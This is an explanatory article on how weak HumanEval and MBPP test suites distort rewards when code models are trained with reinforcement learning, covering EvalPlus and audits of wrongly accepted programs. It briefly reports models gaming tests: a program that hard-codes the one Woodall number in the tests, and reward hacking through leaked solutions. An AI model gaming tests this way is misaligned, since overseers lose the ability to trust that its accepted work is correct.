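# Weak benchmark test suites as rewards for training code-generating models

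## How passing tests becomes a reward

Language models that write programs learn partly by trial and error. A model writes a program for a small task, software runs it on the task's tests, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make programs like the ones that passed more likely. This kind of training is called reinforcement learning, and the number that guides it is called the reward. When the reward comes from tests, its accuracy depends on the test suite, which is the set of inputs and expected outputs for one task.

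Checking programs this way takes little compute, and nobody has to read them. But a program can pass a few tests and still be wrong. HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of programming tasks from 2021 that researchers have used since, come with short test suites that many wrong programs pass. A training run that uses these suites rewards those programs as if they were right.

### Two sets of small tasks

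*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 Python tasks, to measure Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. In each task, the model is given a function's name, its arguments and a short English description, often with an example or two, and must write the function's body. In an easy task, the function must add one to every number in a list, and Codex passed the tests on about nine attempts in ten. In a hard one, the model is given code that scrambles a string by cycling its characters in groups of three and must write code that undoes the scrambling. Codex passed that task about once in two hundred attempts. The OpenAI team wrote every task by hand because Codex had been trained on a large share of the public code on GitHub, which already contains solutions to many existing exercises.

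The suites are small. Chen and colleagues reported an average of 7.7 tests per task. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023), which presents much larger suites written later for the same tasks, reports an average of 9.6 for the original suites, with a median of 7 and a range from 1 to 105. Much of the difference comes from four tasks whose tests compare the program with the reference solution (the program that comes with the task and counts as correct) on a hundred or more random inputs. Without those four tasks, the average drops to 7.3.

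MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) is a Google dataset of 974 Python tasks, introduced in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021). Crowdworkers with basic knowledge of Python wrote the tasks, each with a short description, a reference solution and three tests. The solutions have a median length of five lines. According to the dataset's Hugging Face page, each record also has a separate field for harder "challenge" tests.

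Task 11 is typical. It asks for a function that removes the first and the last occurrence of a character from a string, and its tests are three Python assertions, statements that raise an error when they are false:

```python
assert remove_Occ("hello", "l") == "heo"
assert remove_Occ("abcda", "a") == "bcd"
assert remove_Occ("PHP", "P") == "H"
```

None of the three test strings contains the character more than twice, so an incorrect one-line program that deletes every occurrence passes all three tests. Given "hellolloll" and "l", it returns "heoo" instead of "helollol". The prompt in Austin and colleagues' experiments also included the assertions, so the model received the exact inputs used to test its program.

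The same team checked and edited 426 of the tasks by hand to fix vague descriptions and faulty tests. Later studies start from different versions of MBPP and filter them further, so the number of tasks varies between papers.

### Grading a model and rewarding it

A test suite can grade a finished model or supply the reward during training. Researchers mostly use HumanEval for grading. They use MBPP for both, and it suits both uses because Austin and colleagues set aside 374 tasks for training and 500 for testing from the start. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026), for example, trains a model on 311 hand-verified MBPP tasks and grades it on another 100 MBPP tasks and all of HumanEval.

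The usual grade is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs for a task passes its tests. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues sampled n programs per task (they used 200), counted the c programs that passed, and computed

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the chance that k programs picked at random from the n include no passing one. The benchmark score is the average over tasks. With ten samples of which two pass, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. A more obvious shortcut would raise the 80% failure rate to the fifth power and subtract the result from one, which gives 67%, but Chen and colleagues show that this estimate is biased. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per task and 70.2% with a hundred.

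"Solved" here means only that a program passed the tests. If the suite is weak, the score is too high, but anyone with a better suite can correct it by rerunning the same programs. Errors in a training reward are harder to undo, because by the time someone finds them, training on them has already changed the model.

### The training loop

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In the older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a second model that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. RLVR puts an automatic check in that model's place. The *Tulu 3* team applied it to mathematics problems and to instructions that a program can verify. For code, the check is the test suite, and one round of training goes like this:

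1. The model writes several programs for the same task. In this setting researchers call the model the policy, meaning a probability distribution over the programs it might write, and each sampled program is a rollout. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, sampled eight per task.
2. Software extracts the code from each reply and runs it with the tests in an isolated process. Isolation matters because generated code can loop forever or damage files. The *Co-Evolving* study allowed each run 10 seconds and 2 gigabytes of memory.
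3. A program that passes every test gets reward 1, and any other program gets 0.
4. The training algorithm updates the model's weights, so that programs with above-average reward become more probable and the others less so.

Some studies give partial credit. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) set the reward to the share of tests passed, so passing two out of three earned 0.67. Any reply without a properly marked block of Python received −0.25. Partial credit gives the model something to learn from on hard tasks, but it cannot add information about inputs that the tests leave out.

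The fourth step needs a rule for turning rewards into weight changes. Studies on MBPP commonly use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical language model. GRPO scores each rollout against the other rollouts for the same task. If a rollout earned reward r, and the rewards in its group have mean m and standard deviation s, then its advantage is

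A = (r − m) / s

A positive advantage raises the probability of every token (word fragment) in a program, and a negative one lowers it. Suppose two programs out of eight pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing program gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. If only one passes, its advantage is +2.65, so a rare success affects the model more than a common one. The formula uses only the programs' rewards, so a wrong program that passes gets the same advantage as a correct one.

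GRPO's main attraction is that it needs less compute and memory than PPO, an older algorithm. PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward, while GRPO uses the group mean instead. The full GRPO method also limits how far one update can move the model and penalizes it for drifting from a reference copy, though Zhang left out this penalty.

When every program in a group passes, or every program fails, each reward equals the mean, so the group contributes no learning signal. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic rewards, note that such groups are common even when the check makes no mistakes. Some training methods discard these groups. The *Co-Evolving* study starts with four programs per task and samples up to eight until the rewards differ.

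### What passing a suite establishes

Chen and colleagues call a program functionally correct if it passes the unit tests. This definition is workable for a benchmark, but it can't be used to judge whether the tests are good. That requires a stronger definition, under which a program is correct if it behaves as intended on every valid input.

Both halves of that definition take some work to apply, because task descriptions often leave open which inputs are valid and can be just as unclear about the intended behaviour. Liu and colleagues had to write explicit input conditions, such as a number being greater than zero, for 83 of the 164 HumanEval tasks. One MBPP task is to find the number of squares in a rectangle, and its description gives little other detail. When Austin and colleagues compared 100 tasks before and after hand-editing, their largest model solved 63% of the originals and 79%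 of the edited versions, and many of the edits added missing detail. The Qwen Team (2026) argues in *The Verification Horizon* that tests can only approximate what a person wanted, since people often discover their own requirements when they see a program violate them.

Even when a task is perfectly clear, tests are better at exposing errors than at ruling them out. One failed test shows that a program is wrong, provided the input is valid and the expected output is right. Passing shows only that the program works on the inputs in the suite. Task 11's suite has three inputs, while there are about 141 trillion lowercase strings of length ten alone. Exhaustive testing works when a function has few possible inputs, such as the twelve months of the year, and for some programs a mathematical proof can cover all inputs at once. But no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program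 is correct. This follows from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given non-trivial property.

Even a short test suite catches many faulty programs, but it is much better at catching gross mistakes than errors in edge cases. If tests were drawn at random from the valid inputs, a program that fails on half of those inputs would pass three tests one time in eight. A program that fails on 1% of them would pass three tests 97% of the time and a hundred tests about 37% of the time. Real tests are not random draws, though, and a good test writer deliberately looks for edge cases.

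Comparing the suite's verdict with actual correctness gives four outcomes:

| | Suite accepts (reward 1) | Suite rejects (reward 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Program is correct** | Correct program earns reward | False negative: correct program earns nothing |
| **Program is wrong** | False positive: wrong program earns reward | Wrong program earns nothing |

The program that deletes every occurrence in task 11 is a false positive. False negatives arise when a test is stricter than the task. Some original MBPP tests compared lists in a fixed order where the order did not matter, or required exact equality between decimal numbers that computers store only approximately. *The Verification Horizon* also counts reward hacking as a kind of false positive, in which the model passes the tests by exploiting a leak, such as a copy of the official solution on the internet. But a false positive does not require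 such an exploit, and the one-line answer to task 11 reads like an ordinary attempt with a bug.

Gupta and Joshi define the false-positive rate as the probability that a wrong program earns reward, and the false-negative rate as the probability that a correct one does not. The share of rewarded programs that are wrong depends on both rates and on how often the model writes correct programs. If a test suite accepts every correct program and 10% of wrong ones, a weak model that writes 20 correct programs in a hundred earns reward for 28, of which 8 are wrong. If a stronger model writes 95 correct programs in a hundred and the suite still accepts 10% of its wrong ones, about one in two hundred of its rewarded programs is wrong.

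Reward fidelity, meaning how closely the reward agrees with actual correctness, therefore has to be defined for the programs a particular model writes. It depends on which errors the model makes as well as how often it makes them. The tests for task 11 would work well for a model that never deletes every occurrence. But Austin and colleagues' best model deleted every occurrence in all the samples they drew, so its reward on this task would have been wrong every time.

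### Where the two sets stand in late 2026

HumanEval and MBPP are no longer useful for grading the strongest models. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh et al., 2026) reports that frontier models score 95% or more on both and attributes most of the remaining errors to faults in the datasets. On HumanEvalFix, a variant in which the model repairs a faulty function, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 scored between 99.8% and 100% in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026). Developers now report scores on harder benchmarks. The recent scores in *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review, come mostly from benchmarks such as SWE-bench Pro, where a model has to change an existing codebase, and Terminal-Bench.

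Small models still have room to improve on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which have far more tests per task than the original HumanEval and MBPP. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), four code models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 34% and 78% on HumanEval+ and between 46% and 71% on MBPP+. *Think Twice* (2026), an October report on a new family of small models, still evaluates them on both.

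Researchers also still use MBPP for training, mainly in studies of small models. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on MBPP's 374 training tasks, and its average test reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.49 to 0.88. One run took about 64 hours on a single high-end graphics processor, which is short enough to repeat under different conditions. Zhang, writing in July 2026, trained on 250 MBPP tasks partly because each comes with two test suites, so the same model can train on the same tasks under either reward. The original suites average 3.1 tests per task and the MBPP+ suites average 105.4.

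## Wrong programs that HumanEval and MBPP accept

HumanEval's task 58 asks for a function that takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's program, with shortened names, does this:

```python
def common(a, b):
    shared = list(set(a) & set(b))
    shared.sort()
    return list(set(shared))
```

The first two lines of the function body produce the right answer. The last line then converts the sorted list to a set and back, which can undo the sorting because Python sets are unordered. The program still passes every test that came with the task. Given [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], it correctly returns [2, 3]. Liu and colleagues, who used the program as the first example in their 2023 paper, found that it incorrectly returns [8, 1, 6] when both lists are [6, 8, 1].

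The original tests miss this because of how Python stores sets. The standard interpreter keeps a small set in a table of eight slots. A small whole number goes into the slot given by its remainder after division by eight, so 2, 3 and 4 come out in order, but 8 goes into slot zero and comes out first. The original inputs include an 8, but never in both lists of the same test. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, a 2024 report on a family of open code models, attributes the failure to short test inputs. But the input that exposes the error has only three numbers per list, so the choice of numbers seems to matter more than the length.

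Two papers had measured the problem on a small scale before Liu and colleagues, who describe their work as the first study of inadequate tests in these benchmarks. In 2021, Austin and colleagues wrote harder "challenge" tests for 50 MBPP tasks. Their model solved 33 of the tasks under the ordinary tests but only 29 under both sets, a drop of about 12%. They also found a program in which the model had copied an answer from its prompt. The task was to recognize Woodall numbers, which have the form n·2ⁿ − 1, and 383 was the only Woodall number in the tests. The program returned true for 383 and false for everything else. Austin and colleagues saw few programs of this kind.

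*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes a DeepMind system for programming contests. The AlphaCode team took 50 HumanEval tasks that a small model had solved with 200 attempts each, checked one accepted program per task by hand, and judged 30% of them wrong. In the team's own contest dataset, the figure was 62% at first. It fell to 4% after the team dropped poorly tested problems and generated more tests by altering existing inputs, which raised the average from about 12 tests per problem to 204.

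### How EvalPlus generates tests

EvalPlus, the tool that Liu and colleagues built at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Nanjing University, gets expected outputs for HumanEval tests by running each task's reference solution. This works for any valid input, so nobody has to work out answers by hand, and the main difficulty is finding good inputs.

The EvalPlus team wrote input conditions for about half of the tasks as contracts, which are short checks such as `assert n > 0`. EvalPlus discards any generated input that breaks one. Without this filter, a correct program could fail a test because it handled a meaningless input differently from the reference solution.

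ChatGPT then writes about 30 starting inputs, called seeds, for each task. Its prompt contains the reference solution, a few existing test inputs and an instruction to produce complex or difficult inputs or corner cases. A language model helps because some functions only accept inputs with a special structure. If a function expects a palindrome, for example, random letters will almost never form a valid input, but ChatGPT can write palindromes on request. ChatGPT is too slow and expensive to write hundreds of inputs for every task, so a much simpler program generates the rest from the seeds.

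That program picks an input at random, makes a small change that suits its data type, checks the contract and adds the result to the pool, where it may change again. Three of the rules are:

- **Numbers:** add or subtract one.
- **Strings:** remove, repeat or alter a piece of the text.
- **Lists:** remove or repeat an item, replace an item with an altered version, or insert an altered copy.

The generator also saves fragments of earlier inputs and reuses them. Such small changes can expose the errors in both the task 58 program and the faulty answer to MBPP's task 11. With the lists [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], copying the 8 into the second list makes the task 58 program return [8, 2, 3] instead of [2, 3, 8]. For task 11, repeating one "l" in "hello" gives "helllo". The task requires removing only the first and last "l", which leaves "helo", but the faulty program deletes every "l" and returns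 "heo".

EvalPlus spends up to an hour per task generating about 1,000 further inputs. It grades a program by comparing the program's outputs with those of the reference solution, a technique called differential testing. Outputs must match exactly, apart from a small tolerance for decimal numbers. A program can also fail a test by exceeding the time limit, which is 200 milliseconds or four times the reference solution's running time, whichever is longer. Every grade depends on the reference solutions, so the team rewrote all of them after finding faults in more than a tenth.

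HumanEval+ keeps HumanEval's 164 tasks but increases the average number of tests per task from 9.6 to 764.1. Half of the tasks have more than 980 tests, and the smallest suite has 12.

### How much the scores fall

Liu and colleagues graded 26 models on both versions. For most models, they sampled 200 programs per task at each of four temperatures, settings that control how much the samples vary. They also generated one program per task by greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most likely next token. The table shows greedy pass@1 for seven of the models and the drop between versions, calculated from the published scores.

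| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Fall in percentage points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 12.2 | 14% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 9.8 | 13% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama 34B | 73.2% | 64.6% | 8.6 | 12% |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 71.3% | 67.1% | 4.2 | 6% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 51.8% | 42.7% | 9.1 | 18% |
| StarCoder 15B | 34.1% | 29.3% | 4.8 | 14% |
| InCoder 6.7B | 15.9% | 12.2% | 3.7 | 23% |

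GPT-4's score corresponds to 145 solved tasks under the original tests and 125 under the extended ones. The paper's best-known result is that pass@k falls by up to 19.3–28.9% in relative terms. The largest fall is 19.3% for pass@1 with sampled programs, 24.9% for pass@10 and 28.9% for pass@100.

The gap between a model's scores on the original and stricter tests can shrink or widen as the model gets more attempts. ChatGPT's relative fall shrinks from 10% at pass@1 to 3% at pass@100, because a hundred attempts at a task usually include at least one correct program. For GPT-J, an older and much weaker model, the fall grows from 16% to 19%. On some tasks, most or all of the GPT-J programs that passed the original tests must have been wrong. In training, too, wrong programs can be the only rollouts that earn reward on a hard task.

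The extended tests also changed some rankings. WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, two open models built on Meta's CodeLlama, scored no better than ChatGPT on HumanEval but beat it on HumanEval+. SantaCoder, with 1.1 billion parameters, overtook the 6.7-billion-parameter InCoder.

These reversals depend on very few tasks, and SantaCoder leads InCoder by only one. The EvalPlus team has since corrected some of the extended tests and reference solutions. In a later data file from the EvalPlus leaderboard, GPT-4 scores 79.3% on HumanEval+ and ChatGPT 66.5%, which puts ChatGPT ahead of WizardCoder-CodeLlama again and one task behind Phind-CodeLlama. The drop in scores is more robust than the rankings, since GPT-4 still passes 15 fewer tasks on HumanEval+ than on HumanEval, compared with 20 fewer originally.

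### Which tasks hide errors

Liu and colleagues compared pass rates task by task and found that the original tests had accepted wrong programs at every level of difficulty. Very simple tasks, such as adding two numbers or finding the length of a string, are easy to test by hand because most wrong programs fail on almost any input.

Tasks with several conditions were among the hardest for the models. One task is to write a function that splits a string at its spaces, or at its commas if it has no spaces, and counts certain letters if it has neither. A good test suite needs an input for each rule and a string with both spaces and commas to check that the program applies the rules in the right order.

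Other hard tasks involve cases that are easy to forget. A function that checks whether a number is prime should return false for negative numbers, but a suite with only positive inputs would accept a program that is right only for positive numbers. Tests can miss inefficient programs in the same way. A slow method for finding the nth Fibonacci number that is also prime may work well for small n and become impractical only for larger values.

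The team also lists tasks that need more reasoning, such as computing terms of the Tribonacci sequence. The categories indicate where errors can go undetected, but the team does not report how much of the overall fall comes from each one.

### MBPP+ and newer models

The 2023 paper tested only HumanEval, but the EvalPlus team later applied the same method to MBPP and released MBPP+, which it says has 35 times as many tests as the original. MBPP+ covers only part of MBPP. Its first version had 399 tasks from the subset that Austin and colleagues had checked by hand, and in April 2024 the team removed 21 of them because their original tests were wrong. The team expected this to raise scores by about four points on both the original and the extended tests, so older and newer scores are not directly comparable, though the gap between scores on the two suites should have changed little.

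*Magicoder* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reproduced the leaderboard scores of 17 models. All 17 lost more points on MBPP than on HumanEval, with losses of 4.3 to 14.3 points on MBPP. The losses are probably larger on MBPP because it has only three tests per task, which usually also appear in the prompt.

For newer models, the best evidence comes from open-weight systems, because frontier developers have moved on to harder benchmarks. The *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026) gives all four scores for several large open-weight models, which it compares with the new family of code models it introduces. The first three rows below come from *Magicoder* and the last three from the IQuest report.

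| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 85.4% | 81.7% | 83.0% | 70.7% |
| CodeLlama-Python 34B | 51.8% | 42.7% | 67.2% | 52.9% |
| StarCoder 15B | 34.1% | 29.3% | 55.1% | 46.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.9% | 88.4% | 93.4% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct | 96.3% | 91.5% | 92.3% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 97.6% | 92.7% | 94.2% | 80.2% |

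The newer models score much higher than the 2023 models, but their MBPP scores still drop sharply under the extended tests. GPT-4 Turbo lost 12.3 points, and the three newer models lose between 14.0 and 16.2. On HumanEval, the newer models lose only about five points. Qwen3-Coder's score on the original MBPP tests is close to the maximum, but about one in seven of the programs those tests accept fails the extended tests.

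### From a lower score to an error rate

HumanEval+ includes the original tests, so running the same programs on both suites can only lower the score or leave it unchanged. Each task lost from a greedy score means that a program passed the original tests but failed a new one. If the new test is fair, that program is wrong, so the drops in score are direct evidence that the original suites accept wrong programs.

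How often they do so is a separate question, and the fall alone cannot answer it. Let b be the share of programs that pass the original suite and p the share that pass the extended suite. If the extended suite judges every program correctly, then:

- b − p is the share of all programs that are wrong but pass the original suite. This is the fall in points.
- (b − p) / b is the share of accepted programs that are wrong. This is the relative fall.
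- (b − p) / (1 − p) is the share of wrong programs that the original suite accepts. This is the false-positive rate.

AlphaCode's 30% for HumanEval is the share of accepted programs that are wrong, although the paper calls it a false-positive rate, which usually means the share of wrong programs that are accepted. The difference matters because two models' scores can fall by almost the same proportion on HumanEval+ while their false-positive rates are very different. The next table converts the greedy-decoding scores from Liu and colleagues into numbers of programs, counting every program that fails HumanEval+ as wrong.

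| Model | Accepted by HumanEval | Wrong in total | Wrong but accepted | Share of accepted programs that are wrong | Share of wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 145 | 39 | 20 | 14% | 51% |
| ChatGPT | 120 | 60 | 16 | 13% | 27% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 85 | 94 | 15 | 18% | 16% |
| StarCoder 15B | 56 | 116 | 8 | 14% | 7% |
| InCoder 6.7B | 26 | 144 | 6 | 23% | 4% |

Of the programs that HumanEval's original tests accept, about 14% are wrong for GPT-4 and about 14% for StarCoder. But the same tests accept about half of all GPT-4's wrong programs and only 7% of StarCoder's. StarCoder probably makes many more gross mistakes, which even a short suite catches, while a larger share of GPT-4's errors are subtle. HumanEval's false-positive rate, the share of wrong programs it accepts, therefore depends on the model.

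For the same reason, a large fall in points is a poor measure of how often a model's accepted programs are wrong, although EvalPlus's project page describes a big drop as a sign of fragile code. GPT-4 loses more than three times as many points as InCoder, partly because it has far more accepted programs to lose, but a larger share of InCoder's accepted programs are wrong.

Errors in the extended suite also affect the estimates in the table. Some wrong programs pass all of its tests too, and counting them would raise the false-positive rate. Faulty extended tests can also reject correct programs, which makes the estimate too high. With the later leaderboard scores, GPT-4's rate drops from 51% to 44%. The same calculation on MBPP gives about 71% for both Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-V3.2. Strong models write few wrong programs, so even a modest number of correct programs rejected by mistake could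 account for a noticeable part of that figure.

A benchmark average also doesn't show differences between tasks. With one greedy program per task, the same average could come from a few test suites that accept almost any wrong program or from many suites that each miss an occasional error. These cases could affect GRPO training quite differently, because GRPO compares rollouts within a single task. Telling them apart requires many programs per task, preferably written by the model that will be trained on those tasks.

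## When the extended tests are wrong

A program that passes a task's original test suite but fails the extended one may still be correct. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ together contain about 165,000 tests, far too many to check by hand, and some of them reject correct programs.

Extended tests can be wrong for four main reasons. The reference solution may contain a bug, a test may use an input that the task does not allow, the task description may not specify the right answer, or a correct program may exceed the time limit.

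### Bugs in the reference solutions

EvalPlus takes its expected outputs from the reference solutions, so a bug in a reference solution makes correct programs fail and lets programs with the same bug pass.

Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's original reference solutions, or 11% of the tasks. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled edge cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow on inputs of a reasonable size. They identified the defects by writing their own solutions and comparing the outputs.

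Task 124 asks for a function that checks whether a date is valid. Its original reference solution contains this condition:

```python
if month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
```

The condition should reject days outside the range 1 to 30 in April, June, September and November. But Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so the list of months restricts only the check for days below 1, and the function rejects the 31st of every month. Brackets around `day < 1 or day > 30` would fix it. None of the original tests exposes the bug. EvalPlus generated the date 12-31-1999, which is valid but which the old solution rejects. If the team had kept that solution as the standard, a correct program would have failed this test.

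MBPP+ has similar bugs. Task 806 asks for the length of the longest run of capital letters in a string. The reference solution overwrites its stored maximum with the latest run length, even when an earlier run was longer, so it returns 0 for "Aaa" instead of 1. Zhang found that 48 of the task's 102 extra tests have the wrong expected output.

Maintainers have fixed some of these faults. In June 2024, the EvalPlus team corrected the MBPP+ reference solutions for tasks 102, 459 and 559, and Zhang cites a later report, from 2026, about task 102. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) excluded one task from each benchmark because the task's reference solution failed the extended tests in Dong's setup. Newer datasets have the same problem. *X-Coder* (2026) found wrong reference solutions in 12.7% of 150 synthetic training tasks checked by humans.

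### Invalid inputs and unclear descriptions

MBPP's task 267 is to add up the squares of the first n odd numbers. Its contract requires n to be an integer, but three of the extra tests use floats such as 1000000.0. A program that loops n times crashes on these inputs because Python can't use a float as a loop count. The reference solution returns an answer because it uses a formula instead of a loop. Zhang examined 97 programs that had passed this task's original tests but failed the extra ones, and judged the tests to be at fault in every case.

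In task 639, a function receives a list of names, removes those that start with a lowercase letter and adds up the lengths of the rest. The reference solution also removes names with a capital letter after the first position, such as "McKay". The description doesn't require this, so a program that follows the description fails 38 of the 111 extra tests.

Sometimes the description does not settle the answer. Task 771 is to check whether the brackets in an expression are balanced, and one extra test uses an empty string. Either answer is defensible, but the test accepts only the one the reference solution returns. Of the 81 programs that passed the original tests and failed the extra ones, 60 failed only on the empty string. Zhang did not count those 60 as wrong but kept the other 21, which also failed on other inputs, as real errors.

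Dong's results suggest that unclear descriptions are a common cause of these disagreements. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote two programs for each of 540 HumanEval and MBPP tasks, and 110 of the programs passed the original tests but failed the extended suite. Dong had other models review these 110 programs without seeing the extra tests. The reviewers from three sets of models missed 57. Two models rated these 57 and agreed that in 44 cases the description did not determine the expected answer.

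The figure of 44 is uncertain because no human rated the programs and one of the two raters was the AI agent that ran the study. A third model answered a somewhat different question about the same 57 programs and labeled 38 descriptions unclear, but it gave the same answer on only 7 of 11 repeated items.

Some outside support comes from Richter and Papadakis (2026), who had named twelve MBPP tasks as ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*. Dong's 110 programs include at least one for eleven of these twelve tasks, but for only 56 of all 540 tasks. Some overlap was likely, because they were studying tasks that models consistently misread.

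Richter and Papadakis's main finding is that when a description has several readings, models often settle on a single wrong one instead of giving varied answers. This happened on more than 10% of MBPP tasks and 3% of HumanEval tasks. It makes unclear tasks harder to spot, because agreement between samples is only weak evidence that the description is clear. When every sample fails, agreement is also weak evidence that the tests are broken. Zhang initially treated a task as suspect if no trained model could pass its extra tests, but later found that the models could share the same wrong convention.

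The problem also affects benchmarks built from real software projects. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revision of SWE-bench Pro, describes a task in which the model must use a folder's name when another name is missing. Two coding agents followed this instruction and returned "Sample.app", but the test requires "Sample" because the reference solution removes the ".app" ending. In an audit of failed attempts, the benchmark's developers flagged 54 tasks where tests had rejected solutions based on a reasonable reading of the instructions.

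### Correct programs that run too slowly

Some programs give the right answer but take too long. In MBPP's task 781, slow programs pass the small original tests but exceed the time limit on the extended suite's large inputs. Zhang classified nearly all of these failures as timeouts rather than wrong code.

Whether a slow program should count as wrong depends on the task. If the description asks for speed or implies large inputs, a timeout can expose a real defect. Many short MBPP descriptions do neither, so the time limit adds a requirement that the description doesn't state. The limit also depends partly on the computer. The EvalPlus documentation warns that slow machines can give unstable results and advises against running too many tests at once. Seven of Dong's 110 programs failed because they did not finish, and Dong counted them as defective.

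### An audit of 2,821 disagreements

Zhang's July 2026 audit gives the most detailed estimate of how many disagreements come from wrong programs. It covers all 2,821 programs that earned reward from the original MBPP tests but failed the extra tests during the training of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small code model.

Zhang first checked samples by hand. In a blind check of 24 programs, 8 verdicts depended on faults in the tests. Zhang then checked 20 programs already labelled as wrong and overturned 6 of the labels. After that, Zhang went through the whole set and wrote rules for individual tasks, stating which failures to discount and why. Language models did much of the analysis, but Zhang decided each case and signed the rules. For task 806, for example, the rule discounts failures on the 48 faulty tests, but a program that also fails a valid test still counts as wrong.

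Under the final rules, 1,342 of the 2,821 programs (47.57%) were wrong. The share had been 68.84% under the first rules and 59.91% under a later version, and it fell as Zhang found more faults in the tests. Without these exclusions, about twice as many programs would have been counted as wrong.

Zhang trusts the final figure more than the earlier ones because every new rule could only lower it. The true share could be lower still, since some faulty tests may remain undiscovered. It could also be higher if the rules are too generous, because Zhang accepted any defensible reading of an unclear description, and a program that matches such a reading may still contain a mistake.

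The 95% interval for the share runs from 36.4% to 60.5%, which is wide for 2,821 programs, because programs for the same task tend to fail for the same reason. For example, tasks 267, 639 and 781 account for 248 of the programs, and only two of those are confirmed as wrong. Zhang therefore repeatedly drew whole tasks at random, with all their programs, and recalculated the share each time. Treating every program as independent would have given an interval of about 45.7% to 49.4%. Zhang's interval is about as wide as one from 66 independent programs.

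The share of wrong programs rises to 80.8% if each task counts equally, because a few tasks with faulty tests contribute many programs to the overall total. Zhang confirmed at least one wrong program on 94.3% of the audited tasks. Most of these tasks therefore have a real gap in their original tests, even though slightly more than half of the individual disagreements have another explanation or remain unresolved.

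Zhang repeated the audit for two other small models:

| Model | Confirmed as wrong | Interval | What the interval reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 47.57% | 36.4–60.5% (95%) | Variation between tasks |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 45.37% | 43.2–47.5% (90%) | Variation between training runs |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 62.78% | 61.8–63.8% (90%) | Variation between training runs |

The narrower intervals for DeepSeek-Coder and Llama show only how much the share varied between five training runs on the same tasks, not how much it might change with different tasks, so they do not mean that these estimates are more precise. The Llama figure is also the least thoroughly checked. Some of Llama's failures come from code with invalid syntax, which may be due to how the software extracted the program from the model's reply.

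### Passing the extra tests or both sets

MBPP+ can refer to two ways of scoring a program. Under EvalPlus's official rule, a program must pass both the original tests and the extra tests. Zhang's experiment used only the extra tests, for both the reward and grading.

The choice matters because the extra tests do not usually repeat the original ones. The two sets have no inputs in common on 313 of the 378 MBPP+ tasks and 71 of the 164 HumanEval+ tasks. A program can therefore pass about a hundred extra tests and still fail one of the three originals. In Zhang's runs, 987 of the 70,431 programs that earned reward from the extra tests (1.4%) failed an original test. All 987 came from 25 tasks.

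The choice also affects error rates calculated from a fall in score. If the second score comes from the extra tests alone, subtracting it from the original score undercounts the programs that pass the original tests but fail the extra ones. Suppose that 80 of 100 programs pass the original tests and 70 pass the extra tests, but 2 of those 70 fail the originals. Then 68 pass both sets, which leaves 12 that pass the originals but fail the extra tests and need examining, although the scores differ by only 10 points.

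Requiring both sets lowered Zhang's average pass rates on held-out tasks by only 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points for the DeepSeek-Coder and Llama models. But on one of the 25 affected tasks, the choice could change which programs earn reward.

### Corrections in both directions

A benchmark's average score can stay almost the same when many of its verdicts are wrong. In *CodeAssay*, Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 185 Python tasks and audited it before using it to compare models. One member of the team tried to break reference solutions and tests that another had written. In a detailed review of 138 draft tasks, the reviewer found 7 reference solutions that failed or contradicted their own tests, 28 tasks whose tests required behaviour the description didn't mention, and 59 test suites that accepted a wrong program.

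The team then graded 1,890 stored programs with both the old and the corrected tests. The verdict changed for 170, or 9%. Eighty-three programs went from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass, so the overall pass rate rose only from 91.0% to 91.2%. But the gap between the best and worst models grew from 11.9 to 23.7 percentage points.

The old tests were much less reliable when they rejected a program than when they accepted one. About 1,720 programs had passed the old tests, and the corrected tests rejected 5% of them. Of the roughly 170 that had failed, the corrected tests accepted about half. Some of these reversals may have occurred because the models wrote their programs from the corrected descriptions, which the old tests did not always match. The old tests were also drafts, so these rates do not apply to HumanEval or MBPP.

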